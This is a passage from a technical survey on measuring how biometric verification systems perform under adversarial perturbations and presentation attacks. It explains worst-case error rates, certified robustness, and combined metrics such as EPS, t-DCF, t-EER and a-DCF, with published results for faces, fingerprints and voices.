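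Let M be the highest score an attacker can reach from a given impostor pair within his budget. The worst-case FMR at threshold t is the share of impostor pairs for which M is at least t. If the tester can compute M exactly, as for the linear spam filters, he can draw the whole worst-case curve from one set of maximum scores.

For a neural network, the tester usually can't compute M and has to search for it. In practice, the tester can re-optimise at each threshold, using several attack methods and several random starting points, and count a pair as broken if any attempt succeeds. If one method breaks 30% of pairs and another breaks 40%, together they break between 40% and 70%, depending on how much those pairs overlap, so reporting only the better method could miss up to 30 percentage points. This worst-case count is realistic for an attacker with a copy of the model, who can try everything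 in private and submit only what works. It may overstate the danger from an attacker who gets one attempt and can't tell in advance which method will succeed.

An attack with a shared design needs re-optimising for each threshold, even if the search is perfect. The spectacle frame that gets the most people past a lenient threshold may differ from the one that gets the most past a strict threshold, so a single set of scores may not be the worst case at every threshold.

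### Guarantees against all attacks of a given size

A search for attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case FMR, because a better search might produce more false matches. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) distinguishes empirical evidence that a model may be robust from certified robustness, which comes with a formal guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines a model as robust on an input if its decision stays the same for every permitted change to that input.

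Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such a guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes the procedure for a classifier, and a tester can treat a verification system with a fixed threshold as a classifier with two classes, accept and reject. The tester makes many copies of the probe image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed system returns the majority decision over the noisy copies. Suppose that decision is to reject, and that the tester has a lower confidence limit p on the share of noisy copies the system rejects. The smoothed system will then reject every altered probe within a distance

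R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. If p is below one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

A tester can build a worst-case ROC curve from these certificates. At each threshold, the tester counts every impostor pair that lacks a certificate for the chosen distance as a possible false match, and measures the smoothed system's TMR on unaltered genuine pairs. The area under this curve is a certified AUC. Unless the confidence limits are wrong, which is unlikely, no impersonation attack within the chosen distance can push the AUC on the tested pairs below this value. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, because the certificate depends only on p, σ and the size of the perturbation.

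The certified distance R is often too small to be reassuring. If σ is 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the system rejects all 1,000 noisy copies of an impostor's photograph, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.993, so R is about 0.62. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 76,800 values in a 160 by 160 pixel colour image, changes each value by about half of one brightness level out of 255. The all-pixel attack that Tong and colleagues used could change every value by up to 8 levels, so its perturbation could be about 14 times as large as R.

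Adding more noisy copies raises R slowly. With 100,000 copies, all rejected, R would reach about 0.95. Even 1,000 copies of each of 30,000 impostor probes would require 30 million comparisons, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. In verification, this is partly because the certificate applies only to the smoothed system, so it doesn't protect an operator who deploys the original matcher. A patterned spectacle frame or a replica finger also changes the input by far more than the certified distance. To test against these attacks, the tester still has to rely on the best attack search available.

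### A defence for delivery robots

The attacker's knowledge is especially important when researchers use ROC curves to show that a defence works. In *Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System*, Yang, Mohammadi Pasikhani and colleagues (2024) proposed a delivery robot that checks the recipient's face and voice as well as a spoken code. To protect the face and voice models from adversarial perturbations, they added a neural network called the defender, which reconstructs both samples before the robot verifies them. Using VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrities' faces and voices, they trained the defender on 1,211 people and tested it on 40.

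The researchers tested five attacks that use the gradient of the verification model, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. The defender lowered the EER under all five.

| Attack | EER without the defender | EER with the defender |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.16% | 12.86% |
| PGD | 35.42% | 13.45% |
| BIM | 22.44% | 10.58% |
| FFGSM | 33.44% | 16.33% |
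| Jitter | 37.67% | 16.35% |

The ROC curves also improved. Under the Jitter attack, for example, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.91. Yang and colleagues concluded that the defence makes the system more robust.

The attacker in this test had access to the verification model V, but the paper describes no attack computed through the defender D. The attacker perturbed x to mislead V(x), whereas the protected system computes V(D(x)), so D's reconstruction can disrupt a perturbation that wasn't designed to withstand it. An adaptive attacker would use the gradient of V(D(x)) to look for a perturbation that still works after reconstruction. D is a neural network, so this gradient should be straightforward to compute for someone who has a copy of D.

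The results therefore support only the claim that the defender reduces the effect of attacks by someone who does not know about it. The AUC under an adaptive attack could be much lower than 0.91. Tong and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have broken many earlier defences of face recognition.

The attacks may also have been fairly weak. PGD and BIM both take repeated small steps along the gradient, yet their EERs without the defender differed by 13 points. This suggests that the result depended heavily on settings such as the number and size of the steps. Plotting the EER against attack strength for an attack on the combined model would be a better test. The EER comparison also leaves out unaltered faces and voices, so it does not show how much the reconstruction reduces accuracy in normal use.

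A defence can also fail when the attacker switches to a different type of attack. Tong and colleagues retrained five face recognition networks on images with adversarial rectangles covering part of the face. The retrained VGGFace kept more than 70% accuracy against stickers and spectacle frames, but masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained networks. The exception was FaceNet, where retraining cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against stickers and frames.

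### Perfect fakes and real ones

Some tests assume an attacker who is too strong. The earlier experiment on spoofing one of two traits, for example, gave the attacker the scores of genuine users. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) compared this assumption with measured scores from fake fingers and faces. The fakes rarely scored as well as the real traits. Their scores usually fell between those of ordinary impostors and genuine users, and where they fell depended mainly on how the fake was made.

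The researchers modelled a fake's score as a blend of a random genuine score and a random impostor score:

S_fake = α × S_genuine + (1 − α) × S_impostor

The weight α varies between attempts and follows a beta distribution over values between 0 and 1. The fakes are perfect if α is always 1 and do no better than ordinary impostors if it is always 0. The average of α is how far the fakes' mean score lies from the impostor mean toward the genuine mean, as a fraction of the gap between those two means.

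The table uses the study's fitted values in the numerical model used here, with the threshold at 3.09. For a given α, the fake's score has a mean of 4α and a variance of α² + (1 − α)², and averaging over α gives the acceptance rate. The percentages are approximate and only illustrate the effect of the fitted values, because the study used different matchers with different score distributions.

| Fake | Mean of α | Standard deviation of α | Accepted at 3.09 |
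|---|---|---|---|
| Finger: alginate, or silicone in the 2009 data | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| Finger: gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 3.5% |
| Finger: latex, or silicone in the 2011 data | 0.40 | 0.26 | 13% |
| Face: mask, or photograph obtained without the target's cooperation | 0.38 | 0.03 | 1.6% |
| Face: printed photograph taken with the target's cooperation | 0.78 | 0.19 | 52% |
| Face: photograph taken with the target's cooperation, shown on a screen | 0.91 | 0.11 | 70% |
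| Perfect fake | 1 | 0 | 81.9% |

The perfect-fake assumption overstates the acceptance rate by a factor of about six for the best fake fingers, but it is close to correct for the best photographs. Mean α alone does not predict the acceptance rate well. Latex fingers and face masks have nearly the same mean α but very different acceptance rates, because the latex fingers varied much more in quality and the best of them scored well enough to pass.

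Assuming the worst about the attacker can lead to a worse design. In a later test with new fakes, Biggio and colleagues combined face and fingerprint scores using several rules, each set to reject 2% of genuine users. An ordinary likelihood-ratio rule accepted 37.8% of fake fingerprints on average, while a version designed to resist perfect fakes accepted 49.8%. The rates varied widely across the 25 random divisions of the data (standard deviations of 22 and 28 points), so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the rule designed for perfect fakes showed no sign of protecting better against real ones.

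An optimised perturbation can score higher than a genuine sample, which makes it a worse attack than a perfect fake. A simulation that uses scores from genuine samples as the attack scores may therefore overstate the danger from a fake gelatin finger and understate the danger from an attacker who has a copy of the model.

### Random inputs

An attacker may not need to imitate anyone. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) studies an attacker who bypasses the camera or other sensor and submits random numbers directly to the software. This attacker needs to know how many numbers the system expects and their allowed range, but doesn't need a sample of the victim's face or voice.

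The researchers rebuilt systems for four traits (face, voice, gait and touchscreen swipes), using four kinds of classifier for each. For every user, they trained a classifier to separate that person's feature vectors from other people's, then tested it with one million random vectors. In 9 of the 16 systems, the average acceptance rate for random vectors was higher than the equal error rate. One system had an average false match rate of 3% but accepted random vectors up to 78% of the time, so an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average.

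A verification system can have a low false match rate (FMR) and still accept many random inputs, as a simple example from Zhao and colleagues shows. The system uses one feature between 0 and 1. All of the user's samples fall below 0.5, and everyone else's fall above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on human samples, but it accepts half of all random numbers in that range. With hundreds of features, real samples occupy a tiny part of the possible space. Training penalises the classifier only for errors on real samples, so the classifier may assign large empty regions to the user. The standard FMR doesn't measure this because ordinary impostors' samples don't fall in those regions.

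The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker had to submit raw data, such as image pixels, and the system extracted the features. One system with an EER of 5% accepted 12% of such inputs. Adding suitable random vectors to the training data as examples of impostors largely solved the problem for feature vectors. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 systems accepted random vectors less often than they accepted ordinary impostors.

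These results apply to systems that train a separate classifier for each user. Many face systems instead compare two embeddings by their cosine. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√512 = 0.044, so a random direction would almost never reach a threshold of, say, 0.3. An attacker who submits random images might do better, because the network could map many of them to similar embeddings.

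### From attempts to attackers

An attack acceptance rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

In the numerical model, an attack that raises impostor scores by 2 succeeds 13.8% of the time at the deployed threshold. If attempts are independent, a system that allows five would admit about 52% of these attackers (1 − 0.862⁵).

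Attempts are often not independent. If an attacker submits the same digital file five times to a matcher that always gives the same input the same score, the last four attempts add nothing, and his chance of success stays at 13.8%. Repeated attempts with one fake finger fall between this case and full independence, because pressure and position vary between attempts but the quality of the replica does not. If half the variance in the model's attack scores comes from lasting differences among attackers and their targets, and half from variation between attempts, at least one of five attempts will succeed 37% of the time.

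Differences between users have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found one user whose voice model accepted 55% of random vectors, although its EER was only 3%. Suppose a quarter of users had models like this and the rest accepted no random vectors. The average acceptance rate would be about 13.8%, as before. But five attempts against a randomly chosen user, each with a new independent random vector, would succeed only about 25% of the time, because most users' models would never accept one. An attacker who knew which users were vulnerable would succeed against them 98% of the time with five attempts.

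An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests. If each attempt still has a 13.8% overall chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is at most 5 × 13.8% = 69%, and it reaches 69% only if no two attempts would ever both succeed. Feedback can also raise the success rate of later attempts, and then this limit no longer applies. A tester who wants the success rate per attacker should therefore run the whole sequence of permitted attempts, with the feedback a real attacker would receive, and count how many attackers get in.

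## Combining genuine users, ordinary impostors and attacks in one evaluation

An ROC curve compares two groups of scores, but a system under attack receives three kinds of input: genuine users, ordinary impostors and attacks. The system should accept only the genuine users, so to draw a single curve, a tester has to decide how to treat the other two groups.

### Replacing, mixing or separating

One option is to replace the ordinary impostors with attacks, as in the earlier curves for impersonation. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, call this the spoof scenario and a test with ordinary impostors the licit scenario. They object to studies that choose a different threshold for each scenario, partly because a system under attack still faces ordinary impostors.

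A tester can instead apply one threshold to all three groups and report three error rates: the FNMR for genuine users, the FMR for ordinary impostors and the attack acceptance rate. Studies that keep the threshold fixed usually do this. The remaining option is to merge ordinary impostors and attacks into one group. This gives a single curve, but the curve depends on how many attacks that group contains.

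### The arithmetic of a mixture

Let π be the share of impostor attempts that are attacks. At any threshold, the FMR of the merged group is the weighted average of the rates for its two parts:

FMR_mix = (1 − π) × FMR_ordinary + π × FMR_attack

Mixing attacks with ordinary impostor attempts doesn't change the true match rate (TMR) at any threshold. If attacks make up a fraction π of the mix, the mixed ROC curve therefore lies a fraction π of the horizontal distance from the ordinary curve to the attack curve.

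The AUC follows the same rule. As explained earlier, 1 − AUC is the average FMR over thresholds drawn at random from the genuine scores. Averaging both sides of the equation over those thresholds gives

1 − AUC_mix = (1 − π) × (1 − AUC_ordinary) + π × (1 − AUC_attack)

AUC_mix = (1 − π) × AUC_ordinary + π × AUC_attack

The AUC is therefore linear in π. The table shows the numerical model when the attack raises impostor scores by 2. In every row with attacks, 13.8% of them succeed at the deployed threshold of 3.09.

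| Attacked share of impostor attempts (π) | FMR_mix at 3.09 | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.998 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.997 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.990 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 0.960 | 11.1% |
| 100% | 13.8% | 0.921 | 15.9% |

When attacks are 1% of impostor attempts (π = 1%), they make up 58% of the false matches at the deployed threshold, but the AUC falls by only 0.001. A reader who looked only at the AUC could easily take the system to be robust. The EER is not linear in π, because the threshold at which the two error rates are equal moves as π changes.

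The share of attacks can be as small as 1% without anyone choosing that value. Chingovska and colleagues consider a database with N people and M samples of each. Comparing every sample with every other person's reference gives N(N − 1)M ordinary impostor comparisons. If the database also has one attack for each genuine sample, there are NM attacks, and their share of the combined total is π = NM / (N²M) = 1/N. With 100 people π is 1%, and with 1,000 people it is 0.1%, so the same attack would look less harmful in a larger test.

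Kinnunen and colleagues calculated how the EER of one speaker verifier changed with the share of synthetic and converted speech among the impostor attempts. It was 1.63% without attacks, 12.47% when attacks made up a fifth of the attempts, 20.85% at a half and 30.74% when there were only attacks. By their count, attacks make up about 66% of the impostor attempts in one benchmark and 20% in another built from the same source database, so pooled EERs from the two cannot be compared. For this reason, Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) strongly discourage further use of the pooled EER in *a-DCF*.

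A tester who wants a mixture can avoid the problem by measuring the two rates separately and combining them with a stated π. The test data do not need to contain attacks in that proportion.

### The Expected Performance and Spoofability framework

Chingovska and colleagues proposed the Expected Performance and Spoofability (EPS) framework to make the proportion of attacks explicit and to account for attacks when choosing the threshold. They argue that a threshold chosen only to reject ordinary impostors leaves a system needlessly exposed to attacks.

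The tester first divides the data into a development set, used to choose the threshold, and a test set, used to measure the errors. The tester then chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 for attacks relative to ordinary impostors. If A is the attack acceptance rate, the weighted false match rate is

FMR_ω = (1 − ω) × FMR + ω × A

This is the mixture formula with ω in place of π. The weight can represent the expected share of attacks among impostor attempts, or how serious it is to accept an attack compared with an ordinary impostor. Chingovska and colleagues suggest a low ω for a supervised airport gate, where spoofing is difficult, and a higher ω for an unsupervised portable device.

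A second weight, β, sets the importance of false matches relative to false non-matches. On the development set, the tester finds the threshold that minimises

|β × FMR_ω − (1 − β) × FNMR|

At this threshold, the two weighted errors are as close as possible. With β = 0.5, it is the EER threshold of the mixture. With β = 0.9, the system rejects a share of genuine users about nine times the weighted share of impostors it accepts.

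The tester applies this threshold to the test set and calculates the weighted error rate:

WER = β × FMR_ω + (1 − β) × FNMR

Repeating the calculation for many values of ω, with β fixed, gives the EPS curve, which plots the WER against ω. A second plot can show A against ω. The tester can also fix ω and vary β, or average the curve over a range of weights to get a single number. When β is 0.5, the WER is called the half total error rate, HTER_ω.

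In the numerical model, with the same attack and β = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| ω | Threshold chosen | Attacks accepted | HTER_ω | HTER_ω if the threshold stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 26.1% |

Raising ω makes the threshold stricter, so the system accepts fewer attacks but rejects more genuine users. The shape of the curves also depends on the attack. If most attack scores lie between those of ordinary impostors and genuine users, a stricter threshold stops many attacks while rejecting few additional genuine users, so A falls steeply and HTER_ω rises gently. If attacks score as highly as genuine users, HTER_ω rises steeply while A falls slowly.

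The framework measures how well an operator could do after preparing for attacks like those in the development set. It does not measure the damage to a system whose operator never saw such attacks, except at ω = 0, where the threshold depends only on genuine users and ordinary impostors.

### Four face systems before and after anti-spoofing

Chingovska and colleagues tested the framework on four face matchers with Replay-Attack, a database of 50 people that contains genuine videos and attacks with printed photographs, digital photographs and videos shown on a screen. They weighted both kinds of error equally (β = 0.5).

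They then added three spoof detectors. Two examined the image's texture, one in still frames and the other over time. The third checked whether the face and background moved together, as they do when someone holds up a photograph. The researchers combined all three outputs with the matcher's score using polynomial logistic regression, which learns a curved boundary between attempts to accept and attempts to reject. The table gives the error rates at ω = 0.

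| Matcher | FMR before | FNMR before | Attacks accepted before | Attacks accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 91.5% | 3.9% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 88.5% | 5.7% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 95.0% | 2.6% |
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 92.6% | 5.2% |

Before anti-spoofing was added, all four matchers separated ordinary impostors from genuine users almost perfectly but accepted about nine in ten attacks. At the ordinary threshold (ω = 0), ISV had the lowest HTER and GJet accepted the most attacks. Once ω rose beyond a small value, GJet had the lowest HTER_ω and accepted the fewest attacks. Its attack scores probably lay between those of ordinary impostors and genuine users, where a modest increase in the threshold could reject them. Comparing the matchers only at the ordinary threshold would have made GJet look the most vulnerable to spoofing.

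With all three detectors added, HTER_ω never exceeded 4.1% for any matcher, compared with up to 25% without them. ISV had the lowest HTER_ω at every ω, between 0.8% and 2.7%. Even 0.8% is ten times the 0.08% that ISV achieved on ordinary impostors before the detectors were added, so an operator who expected almost no attacks would have had fewer errors without the detectors.

The best way to combine the scores also depended on ω. In a test with GJet and one texture detector, adding the scores stopped the most attacks but harmed ordinary verification the most. Chingovska and colleagues recommended polynomial logistic regression for ω below 0.2 and ordinary logistic regression above it. These recommendations come from one small database and matchers that predate today's neural networks, so the cut-off is unlikely to hold elsewhere. There is better evidence for the broader conclusion that the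 expected share of attacks should influence the choice of system, because the rankings changed with ω.

### How a spoof detector changes the errors

Many systems keep the detector separate from the matcher and accept a claim only if it passes both. Suppose the detector rejects a share m of real samples and passes a share a of attacks. If the two decisions are independent within each group, the errors of the combined, or tandem, system are

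FNMR_tandem = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − FNMR)

FMR_tandem = (1 − m) × FMR

A_tandem = a × A

The detector reduces successful attacks but also rejects some genuine users. It slightly lowers the ordinary FMR because it misclassifies some ordinary impostors' real faces or voices as fake.

Suppose the detector's scores in the numerical model have a mean of 3 for real samples and 0 for attacks, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its threshold is 1. It then rejects Φ(1 − 3) = 2.3% of real samples and passes 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9% of attacks. With the matching threshold still at 3.09, the tandem system has these error rates:

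| | Matcher alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary impostors accepted | 0.100% | 0.098% |
| Attacks accepted | 13.8% | 2.2% |

The independence assumption matters most for attacks. A well-made fake may be both a closer match and harder to detect, although Kinnunen and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the matcher and the detector measure different things. If the detector passed every fake that the matcher accepts, the attack acceptance rate would stay at 13.8%, even though the detector still stopped 84.1% of attacks overall. A tester who has both scores for each attempt can avoid the assumption by counting the attempts that pass both checks. The product of the two pass rates also no longer applies if the attacker changes the attack to target the detector.

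### The tandem detection cost function

To decide whether fewer successful attacks are worth more rejected users, an operator needs to know how often each kind of attempt occurs and how much each error costs. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, combined these quantities in the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF). Their original version has four costs, with separate costs for a genuine user rejected by the matcher and one rejected by the detector. A later version uses one cost for both:

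t-DCF = C_G × P_G × FNMR_tandem + C_I × P_I × FMR_tandem + C_A × P_A × A_tandem

P_G, P_I and P_A are the expected shares of genuine users, ordinary impostors and attacks among all attempts, and they add up to 1. C_G is the cost of rejecting a genuine user, while C_I and C_A are the costs of accepting an ordinary impostor and an attack. The shares are assumptions about future use, so they need not match the proportions in the test data.

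For a hypothetical bank, the 2018 paper assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a customer and 10 to accepting either kind of impostor. In one setting, attacks are 0.1% of all attempts, and genuine users make up 99% of the rest. Attacks are then about 9% of impostor attempts, so P_A must not be confused with π in the mixture formula. For the matcher alone in the numerical model, the cost is

1 × 0.989 × 0.181 + 10 × 0.00999 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 × 0.138 = 0.181

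Adding the detector raises the cost to 0.198, because the extra rejected customers outweigh the attacks it stops. If attacks are 5% of attempts, the detector lowers the cost from 0.240 to 0.199. It lowers the cost once attacks exceed about 1.6% of attempts.

At the lower attack share, almost all of the cost comes from the matcher rejecting 18.1% of customers. An operator with these costs and expectations would set the matching threshold near 1.5 instead of 3.09. A cost function can therefore show when an operator's threshold is inconsistent with their stated priorities.

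The attack share had a similar effect on real speech. On a 2015 benchmark of synthetic and converted voices, a perfect detector would have cut the t-DCF from 0.1709 to 0.1660 when attacks made up 0.1% of attempts, and from 0.4061 to 0.1601 when they made up 5%. For the real detectors, Kinnunen and colleagues fixed the matching threshold and reported the lowest t-DCF that any detector threshold achieved on the test data. An operator who has to choose the detector threshold beforehand will usually get a higher t-DCF.

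### The tandem equal error rate

The tandem equal error rate (t-EER), which Kinnunen and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require the t-DCF's costs and expected shares, which may be hard to justify. For a given share of attacks among impostor attempts, they look for pairs of matcher and detector thresholds at which FNMR_tandem equals the mixed false match rate. Many pairs do this, usually with different error rates, so they form a path instead of a single point.

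The paths for all attack shares cross where the three error rates are equal. If FMR_tandem and A_tandem both equal x, then the mixture is (1 − π)x + πx = x for any π. The error rate at this crossing is the concurrent t-EER.

In the numerical model, all three tandem error rates equal 5.8% at a matching threshold of about 1.55 and a detector threshold of about 1.37. At these thresholds, the matcher alone would reject 0.7% of genuine users and accept 6.1% of ordinary impostors and 67.5% of attacks. The detector rejects 5.1% of real samples and passes 8.6% of attacks. The shared error rate summarizes how well the system separates the groups, but it relies on a far more lenient matching threshold than the deployed one. At the deployed thresholds, the system rejects 20.0% of genuine users and accepts 2.2% of attacks.

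Evaluating a detector on its own can lead to the wrong choice. Kinnunen and colleagues compared two speech detectors, B3 and B4, protecting the same speaker verifier. B4 had the lower EER as a detector (8.66% against 9.26%), but B3 gave the better tandem system, with a concurrent t-EER of 9.37% against 10.34%. B3 also had the lower minimum t-DCF.

Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge that the t-EER shares the limitations of the ordinary EER. It gives a successful attack and a rejected user equal weight, which is a choice about priorities even though the tester never sets the weights.

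### One score for both tasks

The t-DCF and t-EER require separate scores from the matcher and the detector. Some newer systems produce only one score, which should be high only if the sample is real and comes from the claimed person. For these, Shim and colleagues proposed the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF). It has the same three terms as the later t-DCF, but all three error rates come from one threshold t applied to the final score:

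a-DCF(t) = C_G × P_G × FNMR(t) + C_I × P_I × FMR(t) + C_A × P_A × A(t)

The system's internal design does not matter, so testers can compare a tandem system with a single network, provided the tandem system also produces a final score. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) uses this cost for systems that must reject both ordinary impostors and spoofs.

The a-DCF is closely related to the weighted error rate of the EPS framework. Dividing the a-DCF's three weights by their sum gives the EPS weights 1 − β, β(1 − ω) and βω. The bank example with attacks at 0.1% of attempts corresponds to β = 0.10 and ω = 0.09, so a study that sets β to 0.5 gives false matches much more weight than this bank would. The EPS framework also specifies how to choose the threshold on separate data, which the a-DCF formula alone does not.

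| Measure | Scores needed per attempt | What the tester must specify | Depends on the mix of impostors and attacks in the test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled EER | One | Nothing | Yes |
| EPS weighted error rate | One | ω and β, or a range of each | No |
| t-DCF | Two | Costs and expected shares | No |
| Concurrent t-EER | Two | Nothing | No |
| a-DCF | One | Costs and expected shares | No |

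The last column concerns only the number of trials. All five measures still depend on which attacks the tester includes.

### The ISO/IEC measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing spoof detection. Its second edition came out in January 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023) and covers tests of the detector alone, of the data capture subsystem and of the full system.

The standard's attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), written a above, is the share of attacks that the detector mistakes for real samples. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), written m above, is the share of real samples that the detector mistakes for attacks. For the full system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) corresponds to A_tandem. The 2023 edition added a relative version of IAPAR. Papers use "false positive" for different errors. In this standard it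 means a real sample flagged as an attack, whereas in most work on verification it means an impostor whom the system accepts.

An ISO/IEC example shows why a tester should not pool different kinds of fake. Two detectors are tested on ten kinds of fake. The first catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind will get past the first detector every time but past the second only 15% of the time. The first detector is better only if something else prevents attackers from using the tenth kind.

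No test can include every kind of fake. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that variations in material, moisture, age and manufacture could easily define tens of thousands of kinds, and error rates measured on one set may not apply to another. ISO/IEC also limit the standard to attacks presented at the capture device and exclude overall assessments of system security. An adversarial perturbation printed on glasses could fall within that scope, but a perturbed image file sent directly to the matcher would not.

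### Separate error rates or one cost

A combined cost lets a tester rank systems when one rejects fewer genuine users and another stops more attacks. The tester must also state priorities that a pooled EER leaves implicit. Shim and colleagues regard this as a major advantage, and it is a good reason to use a combined cost when choosing between systems for a known application.

The 2018 t-DCF paper acknowledges that the actual frequency of attacks cannot be determined, since an operator who could detect every attack would have little need for research on spoofing. The frequency may also depend on the system, because attackers who learn that a particular fake works will probably use it more often. A cost calculated from the old frequency will then be too low.

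Very different systems can also have the same cost. In the bank example with attacks at 5% of attempts, the tandem system rejects 20.0% of genuine users and accepts 2.2% of attacks, and its cost is 0.199. A system that rejected 10% of genuine users and accepted 21% of attacks, with an ordinary FMR of 0.1%, would have the same cost. If attacks rose to 10% of attempts, the tandem system's cost would be 0.200 and the other system's would be 0.299.

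A study should report the FNMR, the ordinary FMR and the acceptance rate for each kind of attack, all at the same stated thresholds. Readers can use these rates to calculate the cost for any set of weights, but they cannot recover the rates from the cost. The study can also report the cost over a range of plausible attack frequencies to show whether the preferred system changes.

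## Published before-and-after measurements on faces, fingerprints, signatures and voices

Few attack studies publish their scores or full ROC curves. Most report one or two error rates, and the reader has to work out which scores the attack changed and whether the threshold stayed fixed. The studies also tested different systems with different attacks, so their percentages do not show which trait is easiest to attack.

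### Grids, flipped bits and covered faces in 2018

*Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018) tested whether five crude edits to a photograph could defeat face recognition networks. None of the edits requires knowledge of the network. One draws a grid of thin black lines across the image. Another, bit noise, flips the most significant bits of randomly chosen pixels. The other three cover the forehead and brows, the eyes, or the area where a beard would grow.

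The researchers tested four neural networks and a commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. Their larger dataset, PaSC, had 4,688 frontal photographs of 293 people. They split the photographs into two equal sets and compared every image in one set with every image in the other, which gave about 5.5 million scores. They then distorted a random half of all the photographs and repeated the comparisons. The table gives the TMR at an FMR of 1%.

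| Matcher | Original | Grid | Bit noise | Forehead and brows | Eyes | Beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 13.0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| OpenFace | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 14.9% | 6.5% | 22.6% |
| VGG-Face | 54.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 24.0% |
| LightCNN | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 24.4% | 38.1% |
| L-CSSE | 61.2% | 43.1% | 36.9% | 29.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

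Lower genuine scores cannot explain all of these figures, although they look like the result of an evasion attack. With half the photographs distorted at random, about a quarter of genuine pairs contain two untouched images, and their scores do not change. At VGG-Face's original threshold, those pairs alone would have kept the TMR at about 13.6% (a quarter of 54.3%). The reported TMR under bit noise is 1.3%, so the threshold that gives an FMR of 1% must have risen, which can only happen if some impostor scores rose. Two photographs with the same kind of noise probably produce similar embeddings, even if they show different people.

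An operator who kept the original threshold would therefore have seen more false matches as well as more rejected users. The size of that increase cannot be calculated from the TMR at a recomputed threshold. The commercial matcher's TMR of 0% with covered eyes has the same problem, because untouched pairs should have kept it at about 10%.

Goswami and colleagues concluded that deep networks generally lost more accuracy than the commercial matcher, although they noted that the commercial matcher did worse on covered faces in PaSC. The figures for the grid and bit noise only partly support this conclusion. With the grid, L-CSSE kept 70% of its original TMR and the commercial matcher kept 60%, while VGG-Face kept only 6%. On the smaller MEDS dataset, the commercial matcher started with a TMR of just 24.1%, so its TMR could not fall far. The paper's text wrongly gives VGG-Face's loss from the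 grid on PaSC as 28.1 percentage points, which is the figure for MEDS. The loss on PaSC was 51.1 points.

The researchers also tried to repair the damage by detecting distorted images, smoothing them and switching off the network filters that the distortions affected most. This recovered about a fifth to two fifths of the lost TMR, depending on the network and dataset.

### The same distortions in a 2025 competition

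Grids and bit noise were still effective seven years later. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams submitted face matchers designed to withstand attacks. The private test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 impostor pairs of good-quality photographs similar to those used for visas. The organisers kept the attack settings secret.

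The evasion attacks used a grid, bit noise, and two gradient methods, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM. The impersonation attacks used only the two gradient methods. Both methods computed gradients on a public ArcFace model that was not in the competition, so the attacker had no access to the matchers under test. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the EER for three of the four submissions. The fourth was nearly identical to Gradient Ascent's first entry and had similar results.

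| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | EER 4.11% | EER 12.90% | EER 39.24% |
| Evasion: grid | 71.09% / 24.17% | 73.15% / 30.09% | 53.83% / 42.82% |
| Evasion: bit noise | 81.75% / 22.89% | 99.95% / 50.65% | 94.98% / 55.49% |
| Evasion: PI-FGSM | 40.63% / 11.68% | 27.57% / 16.65% | 41.15% / 39.74% |
| Evasion: SI-FGSM | 14.00% / 6.46% | 20.81% / 15.03% | 41.30% / 39.78% |
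| Impersonation: PI-FGSM | 19.84% / 7.09% | 13.87% / 13.04% | 46.82% / 41.09% |
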